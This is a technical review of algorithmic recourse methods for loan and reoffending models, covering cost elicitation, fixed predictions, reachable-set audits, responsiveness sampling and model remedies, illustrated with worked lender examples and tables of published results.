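| Both | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

If the lender can make only one recommendation, it should suggest the larger repayment. Offering both options is better because each kind of person can pick the one that suits them.

To generate a cost function, the program randomly chooses which features a person is willing to change and how strongly they prefer each one. The cost of a change combines its percentile shift with the number of steps it takes. Going from high school to a master's, for example, counts as two steps. The program then reduces the cost of changing preferred features. If the person states which features they are willing to change, the program uses those instead of choosing at random.

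Yadav and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on the Adult data and on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The method found a recommendation below a set cost for up to 25.89 percentage points more users than strong existing methods did. The users' costs were randomly generated, which favours a method designed around such costs, but it kept its advantage when those costs came from a different distribution than the one it assumed. In a separate evaluation, people preferred its recommendations 57% of the time, compared with 25% for those from Ustun and colleagues' method.

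### Learning costs from choices

A program can ask questions to learn about the person it is advising, instead of covering many possible people. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) presents PEAR, a method that asks the person to choose between a few complete plans, typically two to four. PEAR starts with a probability distribution over the person's cost weights and updates it after each answer by Bayes' rule, which gives more probability to weights that make the answer likely.

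Suppose the lender now thinks there is a 70% chance that opening an account costs the applicant 1 and a 30% chance that it costs 4. The expected cost of the account is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9. Opening it and repaying $2,000 has an expected cost of 3.9, slightly below the 4 for repaying $4,000, so the program would recommend the account.

Before settling on this, it asks the applicant to choose between the two plans. People sometimes choose the plan that costs them more, so suppose that

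chance of choosing the larger repayment = 1 / (1 + e^(its cost − cost of the other plan))

If the account costs 1, the larger repayment costs one unit more than the other plan, and the chance of choosing it is 27%. If the account costs 4, the larger repayment costs two units less, and the chance is 88%. When the applicant chooses the larger repayment, the update is:

| Cost of opening an account | Probability before | Chance of this answer | Product | Probability after |
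|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the two products. The expected cost of the account rises to about 2.75, so the plan that includes it now costs 4.75. The program therefore recommends repaying $4,000 instead.

PEAR selects the questions whose answers are likely to improve the final advice most. It would not ask this applicant to choose between repaying $4,000 and repaying $5,000, because anyone would choose the smaller repayment and the answer would reveal nothing about the account.

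PEAR also allows one feature to affect the cost of changing another. The cost of changing feature k is

weight for k × size of the change + sum over related features j of (weight for j's effect on k × current value of j)

In De Toni and colleagues' example, a person has to raise two features from 1 to 2. Changing the first costs 1, and changing the second costs 0.5 plus the current value of the first. Starting with the first feature therefore costs 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 in total, while starting with the second costs 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. A negative weight on the first feature would mean that raising it lowers the cost of changing the second, as when a degree makes a higher salary easier to get.

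De Toni and colleagues argue that this is easier to learn than a causal model. People may not know how much a degree would raise their salary, but they can say whether it would make a raise easier to get. But PEAR simplifies by assuming that an action changes only its own feature. In Karimi and colleagues' savings example, it would not account for the fact that a $10,000 raise also increases the applicant's savings, so it could recommend more than the applicant needs to do.

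In experiments on synthetic and real data, PEAR needed only a handful of questions to find plans with costs up to 50% lower than those found by methods that ignore individual preferences.

### Rankings, scores and weights

Budde and colleagues divide personal constraints into two kinds. A hard constraint removes a feature from the person's action set, for example because the applicant needs the full loan amount. A soft constraint only makes the feature harder to change. Budde and colleagues propose three ways to ask people about these constraints, in increasing detail. People can sort features into those they can and cannot change, rank the changeable ones by difficulty, or give each feature a difficulty score, with a separate answer for "impossible".

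The program then has to turn each rank or score s into a cost weight. After some rearranging, their formula is

weight = w_min + (w_max − w_min) × ((s − 1) / (s_max − 1))^α

Here s is 1 for the easiest features, and s_max is the highest rank or score that this person gave to a feature they can change. The designer chooses the lowest and highest weights and α, which sets how quickly the weight rises. With weights from 1 to 7 and four ranked features, the results are:

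| α | Easiest | Second | Third | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4.46 | 5.90 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 3.67 | 7 |

Ranking features by how hard they are to change can be enough to change the advice. Suppose the loan applicant can change only their debt and savings account, and cost is the weighted sum of the changes, with debt counted in thousands of dollars. If they rank the account as harder, the weights are 7 for the account and 1 for debt. Opening an account and repaying $2,000 has a cost of 7 + 2 = 9, and repaying $4,000 has a cost of 4. If they rank debt as harder, the weights swap and the costs are 1 + 14 = 15 and 28, so the lower-cost plan now includes opening an account.

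The applicant did not supply the 7, however. A ranking does not show whether the harder change is slightly harder or nearly impossible. Scores should show this, but the formula discards much of the extra information. Someone who scores the four features 1, 1, 1 and 2 gets the same weights as someone who scores them 1, 1, 1 and 4, because s_max is each person's own highest score. Dividing by the top of the scale instead would keep the difference.

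### When people can change fewer features

Budde and colleagues tested how much personal constraints reduce people's options. Their main dataset, Loan, is artificial and has four changeable features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They compared an exact solver with iCARMA, a neural network trained to produce recommendations. The exact solver used the true causal equations and searched a grid of actions, accepting only those that led to a profile at least as typical as the person's current one. iCARMA's training only penalises untypical profiles, so it can still recommend them.

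The table gives the percentage of people for whom each solver found an action that led to approval. The last column gives the percentage for whom iCARMA's recommendation led to a sufficiently typical profile.

| Features each person could change | Exact solver | Exact solver without the typicality rule | iCARMA | iCARMA, typical profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | not reported | 99.9% | 88.6% |
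| 3 | 79.6% | not reported | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.4% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 87.6% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

The third column suggests that the exact solver failed mostly because its typicality rule rejected untypical profiles, a different emphasis from Budde and colleagues' conclusion that hard constraints often make the problem impossible to solve. With two changeable features, nearly everyone could still gain approval, and the solver failed for almost half of them only because of this rule. With one changeable feature, the rule accounts for about 66 percentage points of the failure rate and the lack of a workable action for about 12.

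The typicality rule is also strange to apply to individuals, because it requires a person's new profile to be at least as common as their old one. An applicant with a very common profile therefore has much less freedom than one with a rare profile.

The exact solver's average cost rose only from 0.057 when people could change four features to 0.077 when they could change one. But these averages cover only people who received a successful recommendation, so they may leave out those with the hardest changes. Without the typicality rule, more of these people were included, and the average was 0.096 with two features and 0.135 with one.

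The exact solver's success also depended on which features people could change. In this dataset, changing income affects savings, and changing the loan amount affects the loan's duration. Among simulated people with one changeable feature, the solver succeeded for 25.9% when that feature was more likely to be income or the loan amount, and for 16.6% when it was more likely to be savings or duration.

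Budde and colleagues could test only iCARMA on the real Give Me Some Credit data, because nobody knows the true equations. Its success rate fell from 88.0% when everyone could change four features to 75.3% when each person could change a random selection.

In all these experiments, a program chose at random which features people could change. The results show how the solvers respond to constraints, but they don't estimate how many real applicants lack recourse. A real applicant who can change only one thing may also be able to change it only within a much narrower range than the program allowed.

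### Preferences that rule nothing out

Soft constraints do not remove any actions, so they need not leave anyone without recourse. When simulated people ranked the four Loan features by how hard they were to change, the exact solver still succeeded for 95.9% of them. It recommended changing the feature a person had ranked as hardest for 61.4% of people when it ignored the rankings, but for 44.3% when the weights rose evenly with rank.

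iCARMA responded more strongly. Recommendations involving the hardest feature fell from 85.2% to 2.9%, but typical profiles also fell, from 88.6% to 53.2%. Budde and colleagues describe the trade-offs from soft constraints as milder. This is true of success rates, but for iCARMA the loss of typicality was almost as large as when people could change only two features.

When people ruled out some features and ranked the rest, iCARMA recommended that 44.0% of them change their hardest remaining feature. Part of this increase is automatic, because about a quarter of these people had only one changeable feature. That feature counted as their hardest, and any recommendation had to include it.

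The exact solver's 44.3% shows why asking applicants to rank features cannot replace asking which changes are impossible for them. If an applicant ranks the loan amount last because they cannot reduce it at all, a solver that treats the ranking as a preference may still recommend a smaller loan.

### Asking before or after a recommendation

Budde and colleagues want to ask people about their constraints before giving any advice. Otherwise, the first recommendations may be impossible to follow, and a long series of questions could tire people and reveal too much about the lender's model. De Toni and colleagues prefer to let people react to concrete plans rather than ask them to put numbers on their costs in advance, which few can do.

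These positions conflict less than they seem to, since Budde and colleagues ask for limits and rankings rather than exact costs, and accept that later questions could refine the first answers. The two approaches suit different kinds of information. In the worked example, the program still assigned a 42% probability to an account being easy to open after the applicant had chosen against opening one. If the applicant could not open an account at all, one direct question would have revealed that. But the applicant may not know how to weigh an account against $2,000 of debt until they see the two plans together.

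The available user research mostly supports asking people for their limits first. Budde and colleagues report that Koh, Kim and Jo (2024) found people benefited more from setting limits, such as banning a change or giving an acceptable range, than from assigning priorities to features. Setting limits reduced frustration, while assigning priorities increased mental effort. Choudhury and colleagues likewise suggest letting applicants state their own limits, although their interviewers learned about those limits through conversation.

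GAM Coach, which Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two approaches by showing people several plans and letting them adjust the permitted range and difficulty of each feature. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, its users found it useful and preferred the personalised plans to the default ones. But it works only with linear models or models that a linear one can approximate, and it assumes that features are independent. Choudhury and colleagues add that such an open system could help people game the lender's model or reconstruct private information from it.

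Satisfaction is a poor test of these systems because people may simply like being asked. Budde and colleagues cite research in which people were more satisfied when they could express preferences, but their reactions did not consistently improve when those preferences were followed. A better test would be whether people carry out the advice and gain approval, but none of these studies measured that with real applicants.

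Asking applicants first what they can change also relies on them knowing the answer and reporting it truthfully. Budde and colleagues argue that applicants have no reason to lie, since false answers would only get them worse advice. Honest mistakes are a bigger problem, because an applicant who rules out a new savings account, wrongly expecting the bank to refuse them, will never see the plan that includes it. A lender could reduce this risk by also showing the best plan that changes one of the excluded features and asking whether that change is really impossible.

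### Unequal capacity to act

In a 2020 paper on the philosophical basis of recourse, which Budde and colleagues quote, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano worry that disadvantaged people may need recourse most often but have the least time, energy, money and social connections to use it. For example, if two applicants must each repay $2,000, one who can spare $1,000 a month will finish in two months, while one who can spare $100 a month will need twenty. The usual distance formulas assign both applicants the same cost.

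Budde and colleagues used the Loan data to show what an audit could miss. They let each person change only two features. These were usually income and savings for people with a "privileged" profile, and usually the amount and duration of the loan for everyone else. They also assigned each person a race at random, so race had no connection with any other feature or with the lender's decision. They gave the privileged profile to 90% of the white group and 5% of the non-white group.

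Cost and typicality differed between the racial groups, and non-white women fared worst. Women already faced higher costs than men when everybody could change all four features. The gap widened when the privileged profile went to the top quarter of earners, who were more often men.

The experiment created these gaps deliberately, so it is not evidence that real borrowers face them, but it does show that an audit using the same action set for everyone would miss such gaps if they exist. Neither measure captures a further disadvantage for the less privileged group. Someone who can change only the loan amount and duration has to borrow less or repay over a different period, while someone who can raise their income may still get the loan they wanted.

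Personal weights improve the advice but don't measure this inequality. Under Budde and colleagues' formula, a person's hardest feature normally gets the highest weight, whether they find it mildly inconvenient or exhausting. Two people who rank the features in the same order get identical weights, even if one of them has far less money and time. Bradley–Terry weights have a similar weakness, because a person's choices between plans show only which changes they find harder than other changes. To compare people, an auditor would need answers in common units, such as the number of months a repayment would take or the largest raise a person could realistically get.

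If such an audit found that some people had no realistic option, better recommendations would not help them. Budde and colleagues suggest that governments or other organisations could share the burden, for example through public support, but point out that this would give people a reason to exaggerate their constraints. A lender could also change the model, or offer a loan on terms the applicant can already meet.

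Without such help, advice can make a refusal look like the applicant's own fault. In Tominaga and colleagues' study, one participant received a plan with ten changes, including a doctorate and two side jobs. The participant rated it a fairly reasonable explanation "Because I realize how much I'm not enough". The rule behind the refusal had only compared the size of the loan with the participant's income, and took no account of degrees or side jobs.

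## When no permitted change is enough

A prediction is fixed if no action in a person's action set would change it. If a refusal is fixed, no recommendation can help the person reverse it. Fixed predictions are sometimes desirable. Kothari and colleagues note that a platform trying to identify automated accounts does not want their owners to avoid detection by editing a few details.

When a recourse algorithm finds no action, this proves that the prediction is fixed only if the algorithm has ruled out every permitted action, which most methods cannot do. When it returns an action that breaks the rules, a permitted action may still exist. In one of Kothari and colleagues' tests, DiCE found no action for 42.7% of refused applicants, but about half of those applicants did have recourse.

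### Listing every reachable profile

The reachable set contains every profile x + a that a person can get to through an action a in A(x). An auditor can run any kind of model on all of these profiles, as PACE does. If the model approves none of them, no permitted action can reverse the refusal.

Kothari and colleagues build the set with an integer program. The solver finds the smallest permitted change, adds the resulting profile to a list, excludes that exact change and runs again. The list is complete when the program becomes infeasible. An auditor who stops earlier can confirm that the person has recourse if any listed profile is approved, but can't rule out recourse if all of them are refused, because a profile not yet listed might be approved.

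Each added feature multiplies the number of profiles, so the procedure splits the features into groups with no constraints between them. It lists the combinations within each group, then joins them. Applicants who differ only in immutable features can share one list of changes. The lists do not depend on the model, so an auditor can reuse them for every model the lender considers.

An auditor can sometimes establish that an applicant has recourse without running the model on the reachable profiles. Suppose the data contain 1,000 people who repaid, and 50 of them have profiles in the applicant's reachable set. A model that wrongly refuses fewer than 50 of the 1,000 must approve at least one of those 50, so the applicant has recourse. Kothari and colleagues prove this for any model, but it helps only when the data are dense enough for a reachable set to contain many recorded borrowers.

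### The loan applicant with a spending limit

In the invented lender example, the applicant owes $8,000, has a first degree and no savings account, and scores −2. To open an account, the applicant would have to borrow the $2,000 deposit. Suppose the applicant can repay at most $3,000, in multiples of $1,000.

The deposit connects debt with the account, so these two features form one group. Four possible repayments and two choices about the account give eight combinations. Degree level is a separate group with two possible values, so there are 8 × 2 = 16 reachable profiles. The table gives the scores for the eight profiles with a first degree, and the last column shows what they would be if the account needed no deposit.

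| Amount repaid | No account | Account with borrowed deposit | Account without deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| $1,000 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| $2,000 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| $3,000 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

A postgraduate degree would lower each score by 1. The best score the applicant can reach is therefore −0.5, so no permitted change can reverse the refusal. An auditor who left out the deposit would have used the last column and concluded that the applicant had recourse.

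### Fixed refusals in three credit datasets

Kothari and colleagues listed the reachable sets for everyone in three credit datasets, after dividing continuous features such as income into a few levels. They then trained three kinds of model: logistic regression, XGBoost (a gradient-boosting program) and random forests, which average many decision trees. These are the percentages of refused applicants whose refusal was fixed:

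| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German Credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The lists also gave them a correct answer against which to check two recourse methods, DiCE and Ustun and colleagues' integer program. For logistic regression, the error rates, again as percentages of refused applicants, were:

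| Dataset | Method | Returned an impossible action | Found nothing although recourse existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Integer program | 41.1% | 0.0% |
| HELOC | DiCE | 34.4% | 21.0% |
| German Credit | Integer program | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| German Credit | DiCE | 16.6% | 0.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Integer program | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | DiCE | 34.6% | 4.7% |

The integer program did badly because Kothari and colleagues gave it only separable constraints, although it can accept some joint ones. On HELOC, it returned an action for 85.9% of refused applicants and correctly found none for the other 14.1%. In total, 22.2% had fixed refusals, including those 14.1%, so 8.1% received an action even though no permitted change could have helped them. Another 33.0% had recourse but received an impossible action.

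Impossible advice can be hard to notice because nobody can reliably check many connected features by eye. For the XGBoost model on HELOC, DiCE gave about 27% of applicants a recommendation that changed five or more features at once.

The integer program's 1.3% on German Credit looks odd, because a search with fewer constraints should not miss an action that the full set allows. The likely reason is that the program holds age fixed. In the full action set, age rises when a person stays longer at an address, and the higher age can raise the score.

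All these percentages depend on the action sets. Some refusals may look impossible to reverse only because those sets have the faults described earlier, such as the German Credit rule against asking for a smaller loan.

### How much direction constraints contribute

To see which constraints matter, Kothari and colleagues repeated the HELOC audit with fewer of them. The results for logistic regression were:

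| Constraints enforced | Refused applicants given an action | Given an action that breaks the full rules |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable features and valid values | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| The same, with direction constraints | 85.9% | 41.1% |
| All constraints, including joint ones | 77.8% | 0.0% |

The first two rows come from the integer program and the last from the reachable sets. Without direction constraints, almost every refused applicant seems to have recourse. With direction constraints, 14.1% have none, and adding the joint constraints raises the share to 22.2%. Direction constraints therefore account for nearly two-thirds of the applicants without recourse.

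Kothari and colleagues write that recourse still appears possible for about 99% of applicants after the program enforces direction constraints, and that fixed predictions emerge only with more complex rules. Their table contradicts this, because the 99.9% figure comes from the run without direction constraints.

At least one of the direction constraints is also hard to defend. The action set includes an indicator for having two or more bank cards with high utilisation, meaning that much of their available credit is in use. This indicator may only change from 0 to 1, so the action set allows applicants to start overusing two cards but rules out paying them down, one of the most obvious things a borrower might do. The experiment added all the direction constraints together, so it does not show how many of the fixed refusals depend on this one.

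### People who are not in the data

An audit of recorded applicants can miss future applicants whose predictions are fixed, meaning that no permitted change would alter them. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) therefore test whole regions of possible profiles. They call a region confined if everyone in it has a fixed prediction and responsive if everyone in it has recourse, but many regions contain both kinds of people.

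The invented lender has a confined region. Take everyone with no savings account, at least a first degree and at least $8,000 of debt, and keep the borrowed deposit and the $3,000 limit on repayment. Whatever these people do, their new profiles satisfy

debt′ ≥ 8 + 2 × account′ − 3

degree′ ≥ 1

Approval requires

3 − 0.5 × debt′ + account′ − degree′ ≥ 0

Putting the lowest possible debt and degree into the score gives

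3 − 0.5 × (5 + 2 × account′) + account′ − 1 = −0.5

The account cancels out, so nobody in the region can score more than −0.5. This proves that everyone in it has a fixed refusal, without listing any profiles or looking at any applicant's record.

The proof multiplies the debt inequality by 0.5 and the degree inequality by 1, then adds both to the approval condition, which gives the impossible result 0 ≤ −0.5. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. ReVer, a method by Lawless and colleagues, searches for the largest confined region and its multipliers at the same time. The lemma does not cover features that must be whole numbers, but Lawless and colleagues prove that ignoring this requirement leaves the answer unchanged for many common constraints. ReVer works only with linear classifiers, and its regions are boxes, which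 set a lower and an upper limit for each feature.

The tests of ReVer used two credit datasets and one about automated Twitter accounts. Each test used a logistic regression trained on half of the dataset and divided the possible profiles into regions by immutable features, such as age. It then compared ReVer's proofs with an audit of the training records.

| Dataset | Regions | Responsive, according to the records | Responsive, according to ReVer |
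|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 155 | 91.6% | 54.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 715 | 72.2% | 60.1% |
| Twitter accounts | 20 | 40.0% | 25.0% |

On HELOC, the audit of records wrongly cleared 37.4% of the regions. But when Lawless and colleagues checked the other half of the data, they found people with fixed predictions in only 1.9% of the regions. Most of the profiles the audit missed belonged to no one in the dataset. Lawless and colleagues argue that a lender with millions of applicants will meet more of these profiles, but a region can also include combinations of features that no real person has. ReVer's results are therefore more useful as a warning before a model goes into use than as an estimate of how many people it harms.

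The method needs no data about individuals, which makes it useful to outsiders. Lawless and colleagues applied it to a published Pennsylvania scoring system that helps assess whether offenders are likely to reoffend. The system adds up points for 37 features and classes anyone with fewer than 5 points as low-risk. ReVer found two groups, defined by age and sex, whose members could never be low-risk. One was males under 21, according to *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025).

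For this audit, Lawless and colleagues let every feature except age and sex change, including current and past convictions. Although nobody can erase a conviction, this action set let them test whether a young man with the best possible record could be low-risk, and they found that he could not.

### Sampling the reachable set

Listing profiles is impossible when a feature can take any value in a range, and impractical when there are too many combinations. It also cannot account for consequences that vary by chance, such as a raise that increases one person's savings more than another's. In these cases, Cheon and colleagues draw random profiles from the reachable set. Their program groups connected features, as Kothari and colleagues' does, and draws a change for each group. It rejects any change that breaks a constraint, then adds a randomly drawn consequence.

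They define responsiveness as the probability that a profile drawn in this way gets the desired prediction. One approved profile in the sample shows that approval is possible. If the model rejects every profile in the sample, the auditor can conclude only that responsiveness is probably low.

The number of draws determines how strong that conclusion is. Suppose that at least 10% of draws would lead to approval. The chance that n independent draws all end in refusal is then at most 0.9ⁿ. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5%, the auditor needs

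n > log(0.05) / log(0.9) = 28.4

so the minimum is 29 draws. With 28 draws the risk is 5.2%, and with 29 it is 4.7%. A threshold of 1% instead of 10% requires 299 draws.

Cheon and colleagues checked the method on German Credit, where they could also calculate the exact answer. With 30 draws and a threshold of 10%, the false alarm rate was 0.1% and the test detected 88.0% of the unresponsive predictions. They seem to have overlooked their own formula when they tested a British scoring system for liver transplants. They report using a threshold of 1% with 30 draws per patient, which is too few to flag anyone at that threshold.

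A more basic problem is that a person with low responsiveness can still have recourse. Suppose the loan applicant needs no deposit but can repay at most $2,000. They can reach 12 profiles, and the only one that leads to approval has a new account, a $2,000 repayment and no further degree. If each profile is equally likely, responsiveness is 1/12, or 8.3%. A large enough sample would show that this is below the 10% threshold, even though the applicant could get the loan by taking two ordinary steps.

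Responsiveness can also fall when a person gains options. Without the option of a postgraduate degree, the same applicant would have six reachable profiles and a responsiveness of 1/6. Adding that option halves their responsiveness, even though the degree never helps them. An auditor checking whether someone has recourse should therefore use a very low threshold and, where possible, follow a failed sample with an exact search.

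Cheon and colleagues used a threshold of 1% to study predictions of reoffending. Their models predicted whether the police would arrest each of 29,400 people released from prison in New York again within three years. The action set let people clear their criminal record and take part in education or treatment, but not change their age at release, sex or record of drug abuse. The paper reports that 17.3% of those predicted to reoffend had fixed predictions. But it also gives their number as 5,084, which is 17.3% of everyone in the data, so the share among those predicted to reoffend must be higher. As in Pennsylvania, the changes were hypothetical, and for these people even a clean record would not have changed the prediction.

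### When one change is enough

The notices that American lenders send after a refusal list reasons, usually no more than four. Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, ask how often an applicant could gain approval by changing just one of the listed features. They give each feature a score:

responsiveness score = share of permitted changes to that feature that lead to approval

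In their example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve them with two loans, refuse them with one and approve them with none. Two of these three changes lead to approval, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it scores 1. Age cannot change, so it scores 0.

If every feature scores 0, either the refusal is fixed or the applicant has to change several features together. Under logistic regression, refused applicants divided as follows:

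| Dataset | One change is enough | Several changes needed | Fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% |
| German Credit | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% |

Many lenders choose the reasons with SHAP or LIME, two methods that estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. On HELOC, 77.3% of the lists from SHAP and 92.7% of those from LIME contained no feature that could reverse the refusal by itself. For 59.0% of refused applicants no such feature existed, so no list could have included one. A list may still help someone who needs several changes, if it names the right combination.

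Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues suggest giving no list of features to people whose refusals no permitted change could reverse, because any list would imply that they could do something about the decision. In the United States, withholding the list would conflict with the applicant's right to specific reasons. A lender could instead give the reasons and add that no change open to the applicant would alter the decision.

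Their experiments also produced a model that favored a lower income for one applicant, which Barocas and colleagues thought unlikely in a real credit model. Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues trained this XGBoost model for research, using Give Me Some Credit without dividing the continuous features into levels. The applicant earned $4,100 a month and, if only income changed, would have had to earn at least $581 less to be approved. Another applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66% but refused them at 55%. A lender might have noticed the problem with income. But a rule that income may only rise would have hidden it, and an audit would have recorded only that changing income could not help the first applicant.

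### Changing the model

When a refusal is fixed, the lender has to change something. The easiest option is to compare models of similar accuracy and choose the one with the fewest fixed refusals. On HELOC, Kothari and colleagues' random forest and XGBoost model had almost the same test AUC (0.785 and 0.788), but 31.3% of the random forest's refusals were fixed, compared with 22.3% of the XGBoost model's.

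Models can differ this much because a model gives applicants recourse if it approves at least one profile that each of them can reach, even if it refuses them as they are now. If few people in the data have those profiles, approving them barely changes measured accuracy. For the same reason, a developer who minimises only fixed refusals could end up with a model that approves a few strange profiles nobody would choose to adopt. The lender should therefore also check what the new recourse would cost applicants.

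The comparison has to use the actual trained models, because the type of model is a poor guide. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* reports the same HELOC rates as Kothari and colleagues for logistic regression and random forests, but its rate for XGBoost is 53.1%, compared with their 22.3%. Kothari and colleagues' XGBoost models were almost exactly as accurate as logistic regression on all three datasets, which suggests that they behaved much like linear models, while the later XGBoost model probably did not. On Give Me Some Credit, the random forest left only 0.2% of refused applicants without recourse, but the lender would have had to give up some accuracy to use it, since its AUC was 0.793, compared with 0.844 for the other two models.

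Routine settings can matter as much as the type of model. Ustun and colleagues audited logistic regressions trained on data about 30,000 credit-card customers, using different amounts of L1 regularisation, a penalty that pushes small weights to exactly zero. The penalty had little effect on accuracy, but a strong one left some people without recourse because it removed features they could have changed. The same could happen to the loan applicant who needs no deposit and can repay $3,000. If a stronger penalty reduced the weight on savings accounts to zero and changed nothing else in the model, their best score would fall from 0.5 to −0.5.

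Another remedy is to remove or redesign the features that people cannot change. Ustun and colleagues prove that a linear classifier gives everyone recourse if it uses only actionable features and does not give everyone the same prediction. They suggest that lenders check whether a person can change every feature, whatever its current value. The invented lender's model would fail this check, because someone with a degree cannot lose it. The guarantee also assumes that people can move freely through each feature's whole range, so it may not hold when repayments are limited or features are jointly constrained.

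Removing a feature may make predictions worse, so redesigning it is often better. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing "ever defaulted" with "recently defaulted". If "recently" means within five years, someone who defaulted two years ago could clear the feature by waiting three more. But the lender must also remove the old feature from the model. HELOC, for example, has both a permanent record of whether an applicant has ever paid late and several indicators of how long ago the last late payment was. If the permanent record has a large enough weight, no amount of waiting will be enough.

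Fixed refusals harm lenders too. Kothari and colleagues point out that a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Applicants with fixed refusals can therefore never show, by repaying, that the model was wrong about them.

### Relaxing one constraint at a time

An auditor can look for the cause of a fixed prediction by relaxing each constraint in turn. For the loan applicant with the borrowed deposit and the $3,000 limit, the results are:

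| Constraint relaxed | Best reachable score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | Refused |
| Repayments can reach $4,000 | 0 | Approved |
| The account needs no deposit | 0.5 | Approved |
| Degree level can fall | 0.5 | Approved |

The lender could act on the first two relaxations by giving the applicant longer to repay or offering an account without a deposit. Nobody can act on the last, but it shows that the applicant would have recourse if the model did not take points away for a degree, which only the lender can correct.

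Relaxing one constraint at a time can miss causes that work together. If the lender required a score of 1, none of these changes would be enough by itself. Removing the deposit and raising the limit to $4,000 would bring the score to exactly 1, but an auditor who tried only single relaxations would find no way to reach it.

Cheon, Stewart and colleagues relaxed constraints in this way for the 5,084 people with fixed predictions of reoffending. Responsiveness rose most when they let age at release or the record of drug abuse change. They conclude that removing these two features would largely solve the problem. That might work, but a retrained model could put more weight on other features related to age, so the lender or court would need to repeat the audit.

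### Testing a disputed constraint

An auditor can use the same approach to check whether a disagreement about the action set matters. If the dispute is about a restriction, the auditor first runs the audit without it. Anyone who has no recourse without the restriction is unaffected by the dispute, since a restriction can only remove actions. The auditor then adds the restriction and retests everyone else, and the dispute matters only for those who lose their recourse.

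For a numerical limit, it is more useful to find the value at which the answer changes. With the borrowed deposit, the loan applicant has recourse if they can repay $4,000 but not if they can repay only $3,000. Two analysts who disagree about whether the limit is $2,000 or $3,000 don't need to resolve this, because the applicant can't change the refusal in either case. If one of them thinks the limit could be $5,000, they need to check, because the applicant would then have recourse.

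Disputes about consequences need more care because a consequence affects an action's result rather than whether a person can take it. Leaving one out can make recourse seem to exist or hide it. Omitting the deposit makes the loan applicant seem to have recourse that they lack, while omitting the link between salary and savings hid the recourse of the applicant in the earlier example. The auditor therefore has to test everyone both with and without the disputed consequence.

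When there are several plausible action sets, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues distinguish a prediction that is unresponsive under all of them from one that is unresponsive under at least one. Analysts do not need to agree on which set is right if the prediction is unresponsive under all of them. If it is unresponsive under only some, they have to resolve their disagreement to determine whether the model is harming the person. An auditor who uses sampling and flags a person when any one of the tests fails must apply a stricter standard to each test, because every additional test adds another chance of a false alarm.

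Their study of automated Twitter accounts shows how misleading a poor specification can be. The researchers wanted a model that account owners could not evade, which is the opposite of the aim in recourse. When they replaced the exact constraints with a simpler approximation, they selected a model for which none of the predictions seemed open to manipulation, but 57.1% of them were open to it under the exact constraints.
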